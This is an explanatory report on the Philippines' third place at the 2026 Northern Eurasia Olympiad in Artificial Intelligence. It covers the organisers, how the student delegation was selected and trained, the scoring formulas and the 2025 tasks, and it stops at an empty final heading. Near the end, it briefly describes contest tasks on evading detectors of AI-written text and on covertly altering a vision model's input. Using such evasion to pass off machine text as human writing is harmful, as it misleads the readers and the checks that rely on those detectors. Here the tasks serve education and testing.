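# The Philippines' Third Place at the 2026 Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence

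## The result, the contest and its organisers

The Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (NEOAI) is a contest in which high school students train machine-learning models under a time limit. Two Russian organisations run it, and students elsewhere may enter online. Twelve Filipino students took part in early May 2026. On 3 June, Ateneo de Manila University announced that the Philippines had come third among the national delegations, behind Russia and Romania, ranked by the average score of each country's three best contestants. According to the announcement, published as Asia Research News' *Philippines among top 3 nations in AI Olympiad*, eight of the twelve finished in the top 100 individually, the highest in 17th place. All twelve had come through International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence Philippines (IOAI PH), a selection programme that Ateneo hosts.

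### What an AI olympiad is

Science olympiads are yearly contests for high school students, to which each country usually sends a team of four to six. The best known are the International Mathematical Olympiad and the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), which its organisers class as a science olympiad, began in 2024. It differs from the older two mainly in what contestants submit and how the organisers mark it.

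Contestants at the mathematics olympiad write proofs that human markers read, while contestants at the informatics olympiad write programs that the organisers run on test cases under strict time and memory limits. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes the 2025 informatics olympiad as having six problems worth up to 100 points each. Each problem had between two and twelve subtasks, and contestants could submit up to 50 attempts per problem. In both olympiads, a complete solution exists and earns full marks regardless of how many contestants find it.

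An AI task seldom has a complete solution in that sense. The contestant uses data, such as labelled photographs or sound recordings, to train a model to make predictions about new examples. The organisers score the model's predictions on a hidden test set, whose correct answers contestants never see, using a metric such as the share of correct predictions. Since a perfect score is usually out of reach, the organisers also need a way to decide how good a given score is.

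Two members of IOAI's scientific committee explained its 2025 scoring method in *Inside the 2025 International Olympiad of AI* (2025), from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi that specialises in AI. The method fixed two points on the scale. The lower point was the score of a baseline, a simple solution supplied by the organisers. The upper point was the higher of the best contestant's score and 90% of the score of the committee's own solution. If the baseline labels 60% of the photographs correctly and the upper point is 90%, a model that gets 75% right earns 50 points out of 100 on a straight-line scale. A contestant's mark can therefore depend on how well the strongest rival did, which does not happen with a proof.

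The 2025 contestants had six hours on each of two days, on identical machines with graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models. Maxim Panov, one of the two committee members, recalled that the host first planned to supply smaller, older processors and that the committee pressed for better ones. The committee still avoided tasks that reward whoever trains the largest model. The tasks are more like short research projects than puzzles, because contestants have to choose a kind of model and decide which experiments are worth running in the time available.

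NEOAI tests students' ability to develop AI models, not their skill with chatbots. In Central University's *Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2026*, the organisers describe a contest in which students work alone, develop models and submit solutions for evaluation by "objective metrics". It resembles the main scientific round of the first IOAI, the purpose of which, according to IOAI's *2024 Tasks*, was to train new models, rather than the separate round in which teams used existing AI tools for creative work.

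### Where NEOAI stands in the IOAI system

The LERAI Foundation, a Bulgarian non-profit, founded IOAI in December 2023. The first contest took place in Burgas, Bulgaria, in August 2024, with 41 teams from 32 countries and territories. The Philippines did not take part. By the spring of 2026, IOAI had accredited 126 countries and territories. Under its regulations (IOAI, 2025), each may send a team of up to four contestants to the yearly world contest, and a second team in years when the board permits it.

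IOAI's *Regional Olympiads in AI* sets out three levels below the world contest. The regions broadly follow the United Nations' regional groups. Subregional contests serve countries that are neighbours or share a language or some other tie. Organisers may run them under a regional olympiad or independently with IOAI's approval.

| Level | Who it is for | Examples from the 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
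| Global | Accredited countries and territories | IOAI, Astana, 2–8 August |
| Regional | Africa; Asia and Oceania; Europe; the Americas | African olympiad, Sousse, 9–13 April; Asia-Pacific olympiad (APOAI), 13 June |
| Subregional | Clusters of connected countries | USA–North America olympiad, 4–6 April; NEOAI, 2–8 May; Central European olympiad, Cluj-Napoca, 14–19 July |
| National | Students of one country | IOAI PH in the Philippines; the Brazilian olympiad, with over 700,000 students in its first round |

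NEOAI therefore sits two levels below the world contest. IOAI originally placed it one level higher, counting it in the 2025 regulations among the first four regional olympiads, alongside an Adriatic, an Asia-Pacific and a North American one. The current classification puts Russia and the Philippines in Asia and Oceania, and puts Romania, Serbia and Cyprus, which also had contestants at NEOAI in 2026, in Europe.

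The field could cross those lines because entry is open. In March 2026, IOAI invited coaches everywhere to tell their students about the contest as "practice and preparation", with online participation as the default and no restriction by country (*Northern Eurasian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (NEOAI) 2026*, 2026). Central University describes the contest a little more narrowly, as covering "Northern Eurasia and partner countries". The Philippines is well outside Northern Eurasia, so its students competed in a contest built around another part of the world. This doesn't diminish their scores, but it affects what "third" refers to.

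Some of the Philippine coverage did not make this clear. DitoSaPilipinas.com ran the story as *PH Secures 3rd Place Finish In Global AI Olympiad* (2026), and Newsbytes.PH's *PH ranks 3rd in international AI Olympiad* (2026) put eight students "in the global top 100". The word "global" came from Ateneo's announcement, where it referred to individual rankings, so a student ranked 17th globally was 17th among entrants from all countries. In a headline, it suggests the world contest, IOAI, which did not take place until August. The Russian organisers counted entrants from 17 countries in NEOAI's remote rounds and 105 countries at IOAI in Astana. The Philippines came third among the delegations that entered a subregional contest, and many of the strongest AI olympiad countries may not have taken part.

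IOAI's classification has no entry for "NEOAI", but its subregional list includes a "Northern Eurasian Competition in Artificial Intelligence (NECAI)". In its spring 2026 community notice, IOAI called the subregional contest of 2–8 May the "Northern Eurasia AI Competition (NEOAI)" and linked it to Central University's NEOAI page. IOAI did not announce a change of name in either place, but NEOAI and NECAI are almost certainly the same event because the region, level and organiser match. IOAI seems to have been moving from "Olympiad" to "Competition" for this event, although the North American and Central European contests kept "Olympiad".

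### Two editions

The first NEOAI ran from 6 to 11 May 2025, partly on site and partly online. The 2025 regulations credit the contest's creation to Central University, the AI Alliance and three individuals, including Alexander Gushchin, now head coach of the Russian national team. IOAI's *Northern Eurasia OAI 2025* (2025) records 89 participants from Russia, Mongolia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Central University's staff designed the eight tasks. Neither Romania nor the Philippines took part, so there is no earlier NEOAI result to compare with the Philippines' 2026 placing.

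A year later the contest was much larger. AI Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad (IOAI 2026)* (2026) reports 60 Russian students on site and 164 candidates from 17 countries in the preliminary rounds, which add up to the 224 contestants in the Philippine announcement. The open online format contributed to the growth from four countries to 17, and IOAI's own publicity probably did too.

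The Russians competed in person at SberUniversity, the corporate university of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Everyone else competed online, either on their own or at a local venue if someone in their country had organised one. Each student registered separately and filled in a questionnaire about their background. An official representative could also register a country or an organisation. Students competed as individuals, so a "national delegation" at NEOAI is a group who entered under one flag but did not work together on the tasks.

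IOAI had announced a window of 2–8 May. According to DitoSaPilipinas.com, the main rounds took place on 3 and 4 May, which fits the "two-day competition" described in Ateneo's announcement. The Russian students' programme was longer. The AI Alliance describes a training camp with 12 problems, more than 30 hours of competition rounds and 13 lectures by specialists from Central University, Moscow State University and several Russian technology companies. More than 30 hours would not fit into two ordinary contest days, so the camp evidently included rounds beyond those Ateneo described.

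### The organisers and their backers

Central University is a private university in Moscow. Tinkoff, the Russian bank now called T-Bank, announced the university's creation in June 2023. The university planned to start a two-year data science programme that September and admit its first 500 bachelor's students the following year, www1.ru (2023) reported. It still has close ties to the bank. The rector, Evgeniy Ivashkevich, was Tinkoff's chief risk officer from 2007 to 2022 and a deputy chairman of its management board, according to Startup Village's *Evgeniy Ivashkevich*, a conference biography.

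T-Bank is one of Central University's many backers. In its exhibitor text for CIPR, a Russian technology conference, the bank says that more than 50 companies and organisations helped to establish the university, including the Russian central bank, Sber, Yandex and the state nuclear corporation Rosatom. The university says in *A university that puts your goals and experience first* that it has over 50 partner companies, which help to design courses and offer internships and jobs. An olympiad for gifted school-age programmers suits the university because its partners will want to hire such people a few years later.

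The AI Alliance, the other organiser, is an association of Russian companies that work on AI. Its members include T-Bank, Sber and the social network VKontakte, all of which supplied specialists for an earlier IOAI training course described in www1.ru's *Russian schoolchildren will begin preparing for the International AI Olympiad* (2024). Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, chairs the Alliance's supervisory board. The Russian state controls Sberbank through the finance ministry, which owns half of its capital plus one voting share, according to the Tajik news agency Asia-Plus' *Schoolchildren from Tajikistan invited to participate in the international IT Olympiad*.

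A university founded by a private bank supplied the tasks and coaching, and a state-controlled bank supplied the campus and the chairman of the partner association. The Russian government also takes an interest. When its national team won at Astana in August, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko and the education minister both sent congratulations, published in AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026). Valeria Vorobyova, the Alliance's chief executive, said there that the training system is meant to produce top specialists "predictably and in sufficient numbers", as a workforce on which business can rely.

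IOAI treats the contest as one of its own. It publicised NEOAI and invited foreign coaches onto the scientific committee, and its president and co-founder, Elena Marinova, opened the 2026 camp by video.

### A trial for the Russian team

Russia also used the on-site NEOAI contest to choose who would go to the world contest, IOAI. IOAI's regulations permit selection through multinational competitions if each contestant declares in advance which country they will represent. Central University's *Критерии отбора команд для участия в Международной олимпиаде по искусственному интеллекту (IOAI)* (criteria for choosing the IOAI teams) describes the Russian procedure. Students with a good enough record in earlier olympiads were invited to an online qualifying round, and the best of those went on to the on-site stage. The final ranking had a maximum of 800 points: 600 for results at the on-site stage,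 100 for past olympiads, and 100 for the coaches' recommendation together with an extra exam, which the coaches could set if they doubted that a student's work was honest. Ties were broken by the on-site results.

By 12 May the organisers had named eight students, enough for two full IOAI teams. After two more months of training, these eight won seven gold medals and one bronze in Astana, and one of them was the overall winner. The AI Alliance counts this as Russia's third overall victory in three editions. IOAI's list of participants in the first edition does not include Russia, but it includes "team Letovo". Letovo is a Moscow school, and Russian students presumably competed under its name that year.

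The Philippines finished behind Russia, whose students had strong reasons to do their best. The 60 Russians at SberUniversity had passed a national qualifying round and were competing for places on the strongest team in the world, whereas IOAI had recommended the contest to foreign students as practice. Russia's three best scores came from those 60 students, while the Philippines' three best came from twelve. Second and third place are harder to interpret because they depend on which other countries entered and how seriously their students took an optional online contest.

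Filipino students are likely to meet these organisers again, because Central University and the AI Alliance will host APOAI, the Philippines' regional olympiad, in April 2027. Contestants will compete in Russia and at official venues in other countries.

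## How the Philippine delegation was chosen and trained

The twelve students at NEOAI were found through a search for a four-member team to compete at IOAI in August 2026. Ateneo de Manila University invited high school students to try out for that team, the country's first national AI team, in an open call published by Asia Research News as *Open call for Pinoy HS students to compete in world AI olympiad*. The call did not mention NEOAI, and it gave Abu Dhabi as the venue for IOAI, which eventually took place in Astana.

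### The coordinator

IOAI normally accredits one organisation per country to run the national selection and register the team. In the Philippines this is the Business Insights Laboratory for Development (Ateneo BUILD), part of Ateneo's school of management. Under IOAI policy the accreditation also covers regional and subregional olympiads, so BUILD's programme, IOAI PH, put together the Philippine delegations for all three contests of 2026.

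Ateneo de Manila University launched BUILD on 23 May 2024 as a business laboratory to bring data analytics, financial modelling and generative AI to small and medium-sized companies, according to its *Advancing digital transformation in the Philippines* (2024). Accenture gave grants, a computer retailer gave machines and Amazon gave cloud credits. BUILD also houses a laboratory for digital public infrastructure, a joint project with the non-profit fund Co-Develop (2024). Neither launch notice mentions school olympiads. BUILD held its first elimination round less than two years after its launch.

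IOAI is a young olympiad, and its national hosts vary. IOAI's *Countries & territories* lists informatics olympiad committees in Mexico and Indonesia, education ministries in Bulgaria and Vietnam, and the software company JetBrains in Cyprus. Several countries at NEOAI use older contests to choose their IOAI teams. Romania picks from prize-winners in mathematics, informatics, linguistics and other olympiads, and Serbia uses its informatics selection. The Philippines has an informatics olympiad too, but IOAI PH set up a separate AI contest. This allowed students with no olympiad record to enter, but it left the organisers a few months to find and train a team.

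### From registration to fifteen finalists

Any student in Grades 7 to 12 could enter, from a public, private or science high school. IOAI's own limits are wider: under IOAI's *Registration* rules, contestants must be 20 or younger on 1 July and must have been in school the previous December. The rules also require a selection contest open to all residents who are receiving their education in the country. The Philippine call set out this calendar:

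| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Content | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Until 25 January | None | Grades 7–12, any school |
| Eliminations | 31 January–8 February | Logic and scientific inquiry; open to students new to coding | All registrants |
| Semi-finals | 14–15 February | More technical, moving towards the AI syllabus | Qualifiers from the eliminations |
| National finals | 22–23 February | More technical again; the syllabus covers machine learning, AI ethics and computer vision | Qualifiers from the semi-finals |
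| Team selection bootcamp | 7–8 March | Intensive mentoring | Finalists |
| Training | April–June | Technical preparation for the world contest | Finalists |

Neither the call nor Ateneo's later announcements of the results give the number of students who registered or the number who passed each round. The only available figure comes from Brent International School, which described its student as one of 15 finalists competing for the four places in an undated notice, *Congratulations to Juan Mateo Desuasido*. The notice does not make clear whether the 15 took the finals or had passed them.

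Fifteen finalists is an ordinary number for a last round. Singapore's week-long camp in June took ten students from the top 60 in its national AI olympiad, according to the host university, NTU (2026). A weekend camp at Cambridge trained eight candidates for the British team, according to CHIA (2026), a research centre there. The number of Philippine entrants is missing, so it is unclear whether the fifteen came from a small circle of enthusiasts, with perhaps 200 entrants, or a national search with 5,000. The Philippine informatics olympiad is easier to judge in this respect because NOI.PH publishes the size of its later rounds in advance, with 40 places in the semi-finals and 40 in the finals.

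IOAI's model for national olympiads, developed by the Brazilian organisers, also has four phases. The first two are online multiple-choice tests that introduce students to AI. Students may look things up, and IOAI suggests letting over 60% of them through the first test and the top 20% to 30% through the second. In the third phase, students have a week to analyse a data set, and about ten go on to the final selection. The Philippine plan was similar but much faster, with 37 days from the start of the eliminations to the end of the bootcamp.

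### Why twelve students went to NEOAI and eight to APOAI

The limit of four applies to the world contest, where a country pays more for a second team than for its first. In 2026 the fee, excluding flights, was €1,550 to €2,600 for the first team, depending on the registration date, and €3,000 to €3,700 for the second. IOAI's *Financial Aid 2026* programme, on which the Philippines relied, supports only one team per country.

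None of this applied to NEOAI, which was open and online. Central University's contest page lists neither a limit per country nor an entry fee, so IOAI PH could enter most of its remaining candidates without paying for flights. This is the most likely reason for the delegation's size, though no one at Ateneo has confirmed it. Large delegations are also normal at regional contests in older subjects. The Philippine informatics olympiad, for example, sends 30 students to its Asia-Pacific contest.

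The call had implied that the organisers would choose the team at the March bootcamp, but selection continued after it. A later notice from Brent International School (2026), apparently from May, reports that the final selection round was ending that month. NEOAI took place at the start of May, so the twelve probably competed while the four places were still open or had only just been filled. IOAI asks countries to choose their teams at least two months before the world contest, and a decision in May met that deadline.

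IOAI PH appears to have given NEOAI limited weight in choosing its eventual team, whereas Russia used the contest as a trial. Two of the four students who went to Astana had not been among the eight Filipinos in NEOAI's top 100. In its notice, Brent linked its student's place on the team to a gold medal and third place in the national rankings, and mentioned the NEOAI result separately.

Eight students took part in APOAI, which was held on 27 June, although IOAI's *Regional Olympiads in Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) had scheduled it for 13–20 June. Asia Research News' *Team Philippines wins gold, places 6th overall at first Asia-Pacific AI Olympiad* lists seven students from the NEOAI delegation and one newcomer. Eight is the size of two IOAI teams, which may explain the number, though Ateneo's announcement gives no rule. The selection did not follow the NEOAI ranking. Only four of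 the Filipinos in NEOAI's top 100 competed at APOAI, and two members of the eventual IOAI team did not compete, including one whose school had announced a place in all three contests. IOAI PH may have wanted to give more students experience, or some students may have been unavailable.

Thirteen students represented the country across the three contests, which is consistent with the organisers choosing a different group each time from a pool of 15 finalists.

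### What the students learned

After the world contest, Ateneo described the training in Asia Research News' *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int'l AI Olympiad debut* (2026). Bootcamps covered machine-learning theory, computer vision (analyzing images), natural language processing (analyzing text), audio processing and "VRAM constraint optimization" (fitting a model into a graphics card's memory). BUILD also supplied cloud computers for practice and supervised test sessions.

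Ateneo said BUILD had worked with the team for ten months. Ten months before August is about October 2025, well before the students sat their first round, so the figure must include the organisers' own preparations. By NEOAI, the students had completed the two-day bootcamp and, if the training ran on schedule, about one month of the three-month programme. A month is short for this syllabus, and the strongest students had probably learned much of it beforehand.

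IOAI's *Syllabus 2025 Final* (2025) sorts its topics by whether contestants need the theory, the practice or both. Its example of a practical topic is Adam, a widely used optimiser (a procedure that adjusts a model during training). Contestants should know when and how to use Adam, but need not fully know its inner workings. In May, IOAI (2026) told national organisers that the 2026 syllabus went further into recent methods and now included transformers (the design behind chatbots), audio models, diffusion models (which generate images by removing noise step by step) and systems that combine several kinds of data.

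Larger models of this sort make memory a practical obstacle. A graphics processor works on numbers stored in the card's own memory, or VRAM, and training needs room there for several sets of them at once:

- the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts;
- a gradient for each parameter, which shows how to change it to reduce the error;
- the optimiser's own records, which in Adam's case are two running averages per parameter;
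- the activations, which are intermediate results that the program keeps in order to calculate the gradients.

At the common precision of four bytes per number, the first three items take 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with one billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes before the program stores any activations. A 16-gigabyte card cannot train the model this way, though it could easily run the finished model, whose parameters take up only 4 gigabytes. Activations need more memory when the images are larger, the recordings are longer, or the program handles more examples at a time. When the total exceeds the card's memory, the program usually stops with an error.

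A contestant can reduce memory use in several ways. Smaller batches of examples need less memory for activations. A simpler optimiser that keeps no running averages cuts the fixed memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 8, though it often takes more tuning. Training only a small part of a ready-trained model and freezing the rest usually saves the most. If the student trains 1% of the billion parameters, the gradients and Adam's records take up about 0.12 gigabytes instead of 12. Another method discards activations and recalculates them when needed, but this slows training, which is a drawback in a six-hour contest. Outside a contest, a developer might rent a card with more memory, but APOAI's contestants all worked in the same cloud environment, so they had to fit their models into the memory available.

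### The schools behind the delegation

Six of the 12 students in the NEOAI delegation came from the Philippine Science High School, a state-run system for gifted students. It has 16 campuses under the Department of Science and Technology, according to Gulf News' *Pisay power*, and admits students by competitive examination. The other six each attended a different private school, including the American school Stanford Online High School.

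| School | Type | Region | NEOAI | APOAI | IOAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine Science High School, Calabarzon | State, selective | Calabarzon | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Philippine Science High School, Main Campus | State, selective | Metro Manila | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Philippine Science High School, Central Luzon | State, selective | Central Luzon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brent International School Manila | Private | Calabarzon | 1 | 0 | 1 |
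| De La Salle University–Dasmariñas High School | Private | Calabarzon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grace Christian College | Private | Metro Manila | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| St. Scholastica's Academy of Marikina | Private | Metro Manila | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| University of Mindanao Ilang High School | Private | Davao Region | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stanford Online High School | Private | Online | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the twelve delegates attended an ordinary public high school, as most Filipino teenagers do. Ten went to schools in Metro Manila or the neighboring regions of Calabarzon and Central Luzon. These three regions have about two-fifths of the country's population. One delegate came from Mindanao, in the south, and none came from a school in the Visayas, the central islands.

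The organisers' call promised students in all 17 regions an equal opportunity to qualify. Entry was free, students could take part online, and the first round required no coding. Student groups helped publicise the eliminations, including groups at universities in Naga, Zamboanga and Cagayan de Oro, all far from the capital. None of the twelve came from a school in those cities' regions.

Free online entry spares students fees and travel costs but does not provide a good computer, a steady connection or earlier programming lessons. The short schedule probably added to the difficulty. Good News Pilipinas' *Philippines Opens Search for First National Team to World AI Olympiad* (2026) appeared on 16 January, nine days before registration closed. A beginner who did well in the eliminations then had two weeks to prepare for the much more technical national finals. The organisers reserved intensive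 mentoring for finalists, so students who already knew some machine learning had a clear advantage in the rounds that decided who would receive it.

Twelve students are too few to measure access by region, and without registration figures it is impossible to tell whether public-school students didn't enter or entered but weren't selected. The student from Mindanao also made all three teams, so attending a school far from Manila did not rule out selection.

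### Who paid

IOAI PH was free for students. Asia Research News lists the Joy-Nostalg group, Times Paint and the Tiu family as sponsors for NEOAI, and the Analytics and AI Association of the Philippines as a community partner. The same three sponsors supported the APOAI team, which took the contest at Ateneo under independent supervisors. Ateneo has not published how much the sponsors gave.

The world contest was the expensive one, and IOAI covered the delegation's travel, lodging, meals and registration. IOAI approved 40 of the 43 applications for aid that year. Dashlabs.ai, a health-technology company, and a second family joined the local supporters.

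Government support appears only at this last stage. The January call presented the programme as a "whole-of-nation" effort in line with the plans of the education, science and technology departments, but it also sought partners to help with travel and registration costs. Ateneo listed no government backer in its NEOAI announcement. In August it credited the Office of the President, the Office of the Executive Secretary, the Department of Education and the science department's education institute, but did not specify what each contributed. On the published record, a private university and private sponsors supported the delegation that came third at NEOAI, although the state had educated half of its members.

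## What the contest tasks asked students to do

Ateneo reported that NEOAI's 2026 tasks covered machine learning, computer vision and audio. Public collections include the 2025 tasks but not the 2026 ones, so the best guides to the work are the 2025 tasks and the rules of the world contest, IOAI. Central University modelled NEOAI's format on "leading global AI competitions".

### From the data to a submission

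Students start with working code. IOAI's *Call For Tasks*, which invites researchers to propose tasks for the 2027 world contest, requires each practical task to include a written statement, code that loads the data, a baseline and an evaluation function (the program that calculates the metric). The baseline is usually crude. In a photograph task, it might predict the label from the average colour. But it shows students the required answer format and gives them a score to beat.

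Organisers usually divide the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, which includes the correct answers. Contestants receive a provisional score on the validation set during the contest, and their final score is based on the hidden test set.

After first looking at the data, students guess what is limiting the model's score, change something, train again and check the result, repeating these steps until their last submission. Suppose they have to identify the species of animals in photographs from forest cameras, and the baseline model does well on the training photographs but badly on the validation set. A student who opens some of the files might find that the training photographs were taken by day and the validation photographs at night. Darkening the training photographs and removing their colour could then help more than using a larger model.

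Under the contest rules that IOAI (2025) issued for Beijing, students could be required to submit code, a trained model, a file of predictions or some combination of these, depending on the task. Training had to finish within the six hours, so a student whose best model was still training at the end had to submit an earlier one.

Every contestant in Beijing had a graphics processor with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. They could open the websites of the main Python libraries and a translation site, but little else on the internet. They could not download pre-trained models and could use only those included in the installed packages, such as ResNet, a family of image-recognition models. The contest environment did not include TensorFlow or Keras, which many introductory courses teach, so students who had learned on them had to do the same work in PyTorch. IOAI has since published the six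 Beijing tasks with reference solutions and the exact version of every package, so anyone can rebuild the environment.

In the AI Models Track of IOAI 2026, AI systems attempted the students' tasks. IOAI allowed 50 submissions per problem and aimed to keep each submission's running time under 30 minutes. The submission environment was meant to resemble the main contest's, so the students' limits were probably similar. Six hours for three problems averages two hours per problem, enough for four 30-minute runs or twelve 10-minute runs.

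NEOAI's remote entrants worked at home or in local venues, where equipment differs. The 2025 tasks were on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website that lets users train models on its graphics processors. If the 2026 contest ran the same way, a student with an ordinary laptop could have used the same kind of processor as everyone else.

### From a metric to points

Students have to read the metric carefully because it determines which model wins. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the simplest metric, but it works badly when one answer is much more common than the others. In an invented set of 1,000 photographs of machine parts, 50 show a crack. A program that always answers "no crack" is 95% accurate, though it finds no cracks. A student's model that flags 60 photographs, 40 of them correctly, raises 20 false alarms and misses 10 cracks. Its accuracy is 97%, only two percentage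 points higher, although it finds 40 of the 50 cracks.

The F1 score, another metric in IOAI's rules, separates the two clearly. It combines precision, the share of flags that are right (40 of 60), with recall, the share of cracks that the model finds (40 of 50):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.8 / 1.467 ≈ 0.73

A program that flags nothing gets an F1 score of zero, so a student who tunes a model for accuracy when the organisers score F1 can lose a lot of credit.

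Organisers can't simply add up raw metrics from different tasks, since one may be a percentage and another a distance in metres. IOAI's 2025 rules put every task on a common scale:

points = 100 × (S − B) / (U − B)

S is the student's raw score, B is the baseline's, and U, the upper point, is the higher of the best contestant's score and 90% of the committee's.

In another invented task, students identify frog species from 1,000 hidden recordings. The baseline gets 620 right, a student's model 800 and the committee's solution 920, so 90% of the committee's score is 82.8%. If the best contestant gets 860 right, the upper point is 86%, and the student earns 100 × (80 − 62) / (86 − 62) = 75 points. If the best contestant gets only 810 right, the upper point is 82.8%, and the student earns 86.5 points.

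| Entry (invented) | Correct out of 1,000 | Points if the best contestant gets 860 | Points if the best contestant gets 810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 620 | 0 | 0 |
| Student | 800 | 75.0 | 86.5 |
| Best contestant | 860 or 810 | 100 | 91.3 |

The student scores 11.5 points lower against the stronger rival. Luck also affects the score. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will typically get about 13 more or fewer than 800 recordings right on a fresh set of 1,000, which is worth roughly five points in the first case.

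The 90% rule stops a weak field from earning full marks on a hard task, but it can fail when the baseline is strong, because it uses 90% of the committee's raw score rather than 90% of the committee's improvement over the baseline. If the baseline scores 88% and the committee 95%, the rule gives 85.5%, which is below the baseline. The best contestant's score alone then sets the top of the scale, so a top score of 89% could earn 100 points for getting ten more items right than the baseline.

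Ateneo reported NEOAI scores in the hundreds, to two decimal places. Totals on IOAI's scale have the same form, but Central University may have used a different scoring formula.

### Why a visible leaderboard can mislead

A model overfits when it learns incidental details of its training data along with the real pattern. If every recording of one frog species came from the same pond, the model may learn the sound of traffic near that pond. It will then do very well on the training set and fail on recordings from elsewhere.

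Contestants can overfit a leaderboard in much the same way, even though they never see its answers. Each submission returns a score, and a student who keeps whatever raised it is fitting the validation set by trial and error. Suppose the validation set has 200 items and a student submits 50 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%. Each score would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the highest-scoring one would average about 86% on the validation set but only about 80% on the hidden test set. In practice, versions of one model share most of their mistakes, so the drop is usually smaller.

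Scores can drop enough on hidden data to change a ranking. In a Kaggle contest on detecting AI-written text, the entrant who finished 21st had a public score of 0.986 but only 0.932 on the hidden data. Another of the entrant's submissions would have scored 0.957. DCASE, a research challenge in audio analysis, publishes development and evaluation scores for each system. In a 2026 task for language models that process sound, the first-listed system scored 70.50% on the development data and 58.33% on the evaluation set. Harder questions in the evaluation set may explain part of that drop.

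IOAI reports validation and test scores separately. During the 2025 contest, students saw their own results on the validation data, the baseline's score and the best score so far. They did not see their rivals' ranks, though people outside the hall could follow the leaderboard live. Team leaders received the test scores on paper afterwards. China's national final that year also used two leaderboards and gave students six hours to solve four problems, according to IOAI's *NOAI China Finals 2025*.

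A careful student checks a model privately with five-fold cross-validation. The student splits the training data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. The average is steadier than a single score, and it uses up no submissions. But five training runs at ten minutes each take 50 of the 120 minutes available for a task, so students often have to decide how far to trust a score they have not checked.

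### What IOAI looks for in a task

IOAI judges proposals on six criteria, the first of which it calls "hammer resistance". A hammer is a general-purpose method that a student could apply without thinking about the problem, such as taking a ready-trained model and training it further on the new data. One of IOAI's 2024 tasks resisted this by asking contestants to adapt a language model to text in an unknown language that the organisers had also put into cipher. What a model had learned about English words was of little use, so students had to look for patterns that the cipher had left intact.

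A good task also requires several insights and gives partial credit for finding some of them. In the frog example, filtering out rain noise might raise a model's score from 62% to 70%, and correcting for differences in microphone quality might raise it to 78%. With the upper point at 86%, a student would earn 33 points for the first insight and 67 for both. A student using a general method may also earn some points, but should score well below the maximum.

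Speed is the third requirement. IOAI wants a task to run in under ten minutes on a T4, an older Nvidia card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and solution files to be no larger than one gigabyte. These limits leave contestants more time for ideas and make practice cheaper, since free online notebooks often include a T4.

The other criteria are educational value, suitable data and originality. IOAI does not want authors to reuse problems from other contests, but only half of the contest is entirely new to the students, because the first day builds on three tasks they have had at home for a month. In 2025, an at-home task on forecasting weather from satellite data led to a first-day task on counting chickens. For 2027, IOAI has also asked for theoretical tasks, including some for pen and paper.

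These criteria apply to the world contest, but most of NEOAI's 2025 set would suit IOAI's description well.

### The eight tasks of 2025

| Task | Field | What students had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Broken BERT | Language | Repair the damaged word table of a language model |
| Intent Detection & Slot Filling | Language | Work out what users want from requests in several languages |
| Evading AI-Generated Text Detection | Language | Produce AI text that detectors take for human writing |
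| Cluster Pictures | Vision | Group pieces of images without any labels |
| Cuties Segmentation | Vision | Mark which pixels belong to cartoon characters |
| Underfitting CV | Vision | Improve vision models that have learned too little |
| Hogspell Challenge | Image generation | Steer an image generator into drawing hogs |
| Tricy Table | Tabular data | Derive useful new columns from a table |

These eight problems almost certainly belong to NEOAI, although public lists of olympiad problems put them next to an entry for a 2025 Asia-Pacific contest. IOAI counted eight challenges at NEOAI in 2025, and both the AI Alliance and Ateneo say the first Asia-Pacific olympiad was in 2026.

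In Broken BERT, students had to repair BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT first looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table that gives a list of numbers for it. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. In the standard English version, the table has about 30,000 rows of 768 numbers, or roughly 23 million of the model's 110 million parameters. If the table is damaged, the later layers still work but receive meaningless input.

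The right repair depends on the damage. If someone has shuffled the rows, the correct numbers are still there, and the student has to match rows to words. If random numbers have replaced some rows, the student first has to find those rows, perhaps by looking for unusually large or small values. The student can then freeze the rest of the model and retrain those rows by having BERT guess missing words in ordinary sentences. Retraining the whole model takes longer, needs more memory and can damage the layers that were sound.

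A voice assistant uses intent detection to identify what a request is for and slot filling to extract its details. For "wake me at six tomorrow", the intent is to set an alarm, and the slots are the time (six) and the date (tomorrow). The model must assign one label to the whole sentence and another to each word. A common strict metric counts a sentence as correct only if every label is right. If a model gets the intent right in 95% of sentences and all the slots right in 90%, between 85% and 90% of sentences are entirely correct, depending on how often both errors occur in the same sentence. Working in several languages makes the task harder, because a model that has learned where the time usually appears in English sentences may mislabel it in Mongolian ones.

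In the evasion task, students attacked a model instead of building one. A detector estimates the probability that a machine wrote a text, and the student looks for wording that lowers the estimate, for example by replacing predictable words or varying sentence length. A task like this needs a second requirement, such as keeping the meaning of a given text, because otherwise gibberish might get the best score.

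The evasion task was also useful preparation for the world contest a year later. The AI Alliance reported that the second round of IOAI 2026 included the reverse problem, in which contestants built a detector of AI-written text. In another task in that round, they covertly altered a vision model's input to change its behaviour. The Hogspell task resembled one at IOAI 2024, where contestants changed an image generator's parameters so that it drew a zebra when asked for a giraffe. A student who had worked through NEOAI's 2025 tasks would have met several kinds of problem that IOAI uses.

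### What the Filipino students faced in 2026

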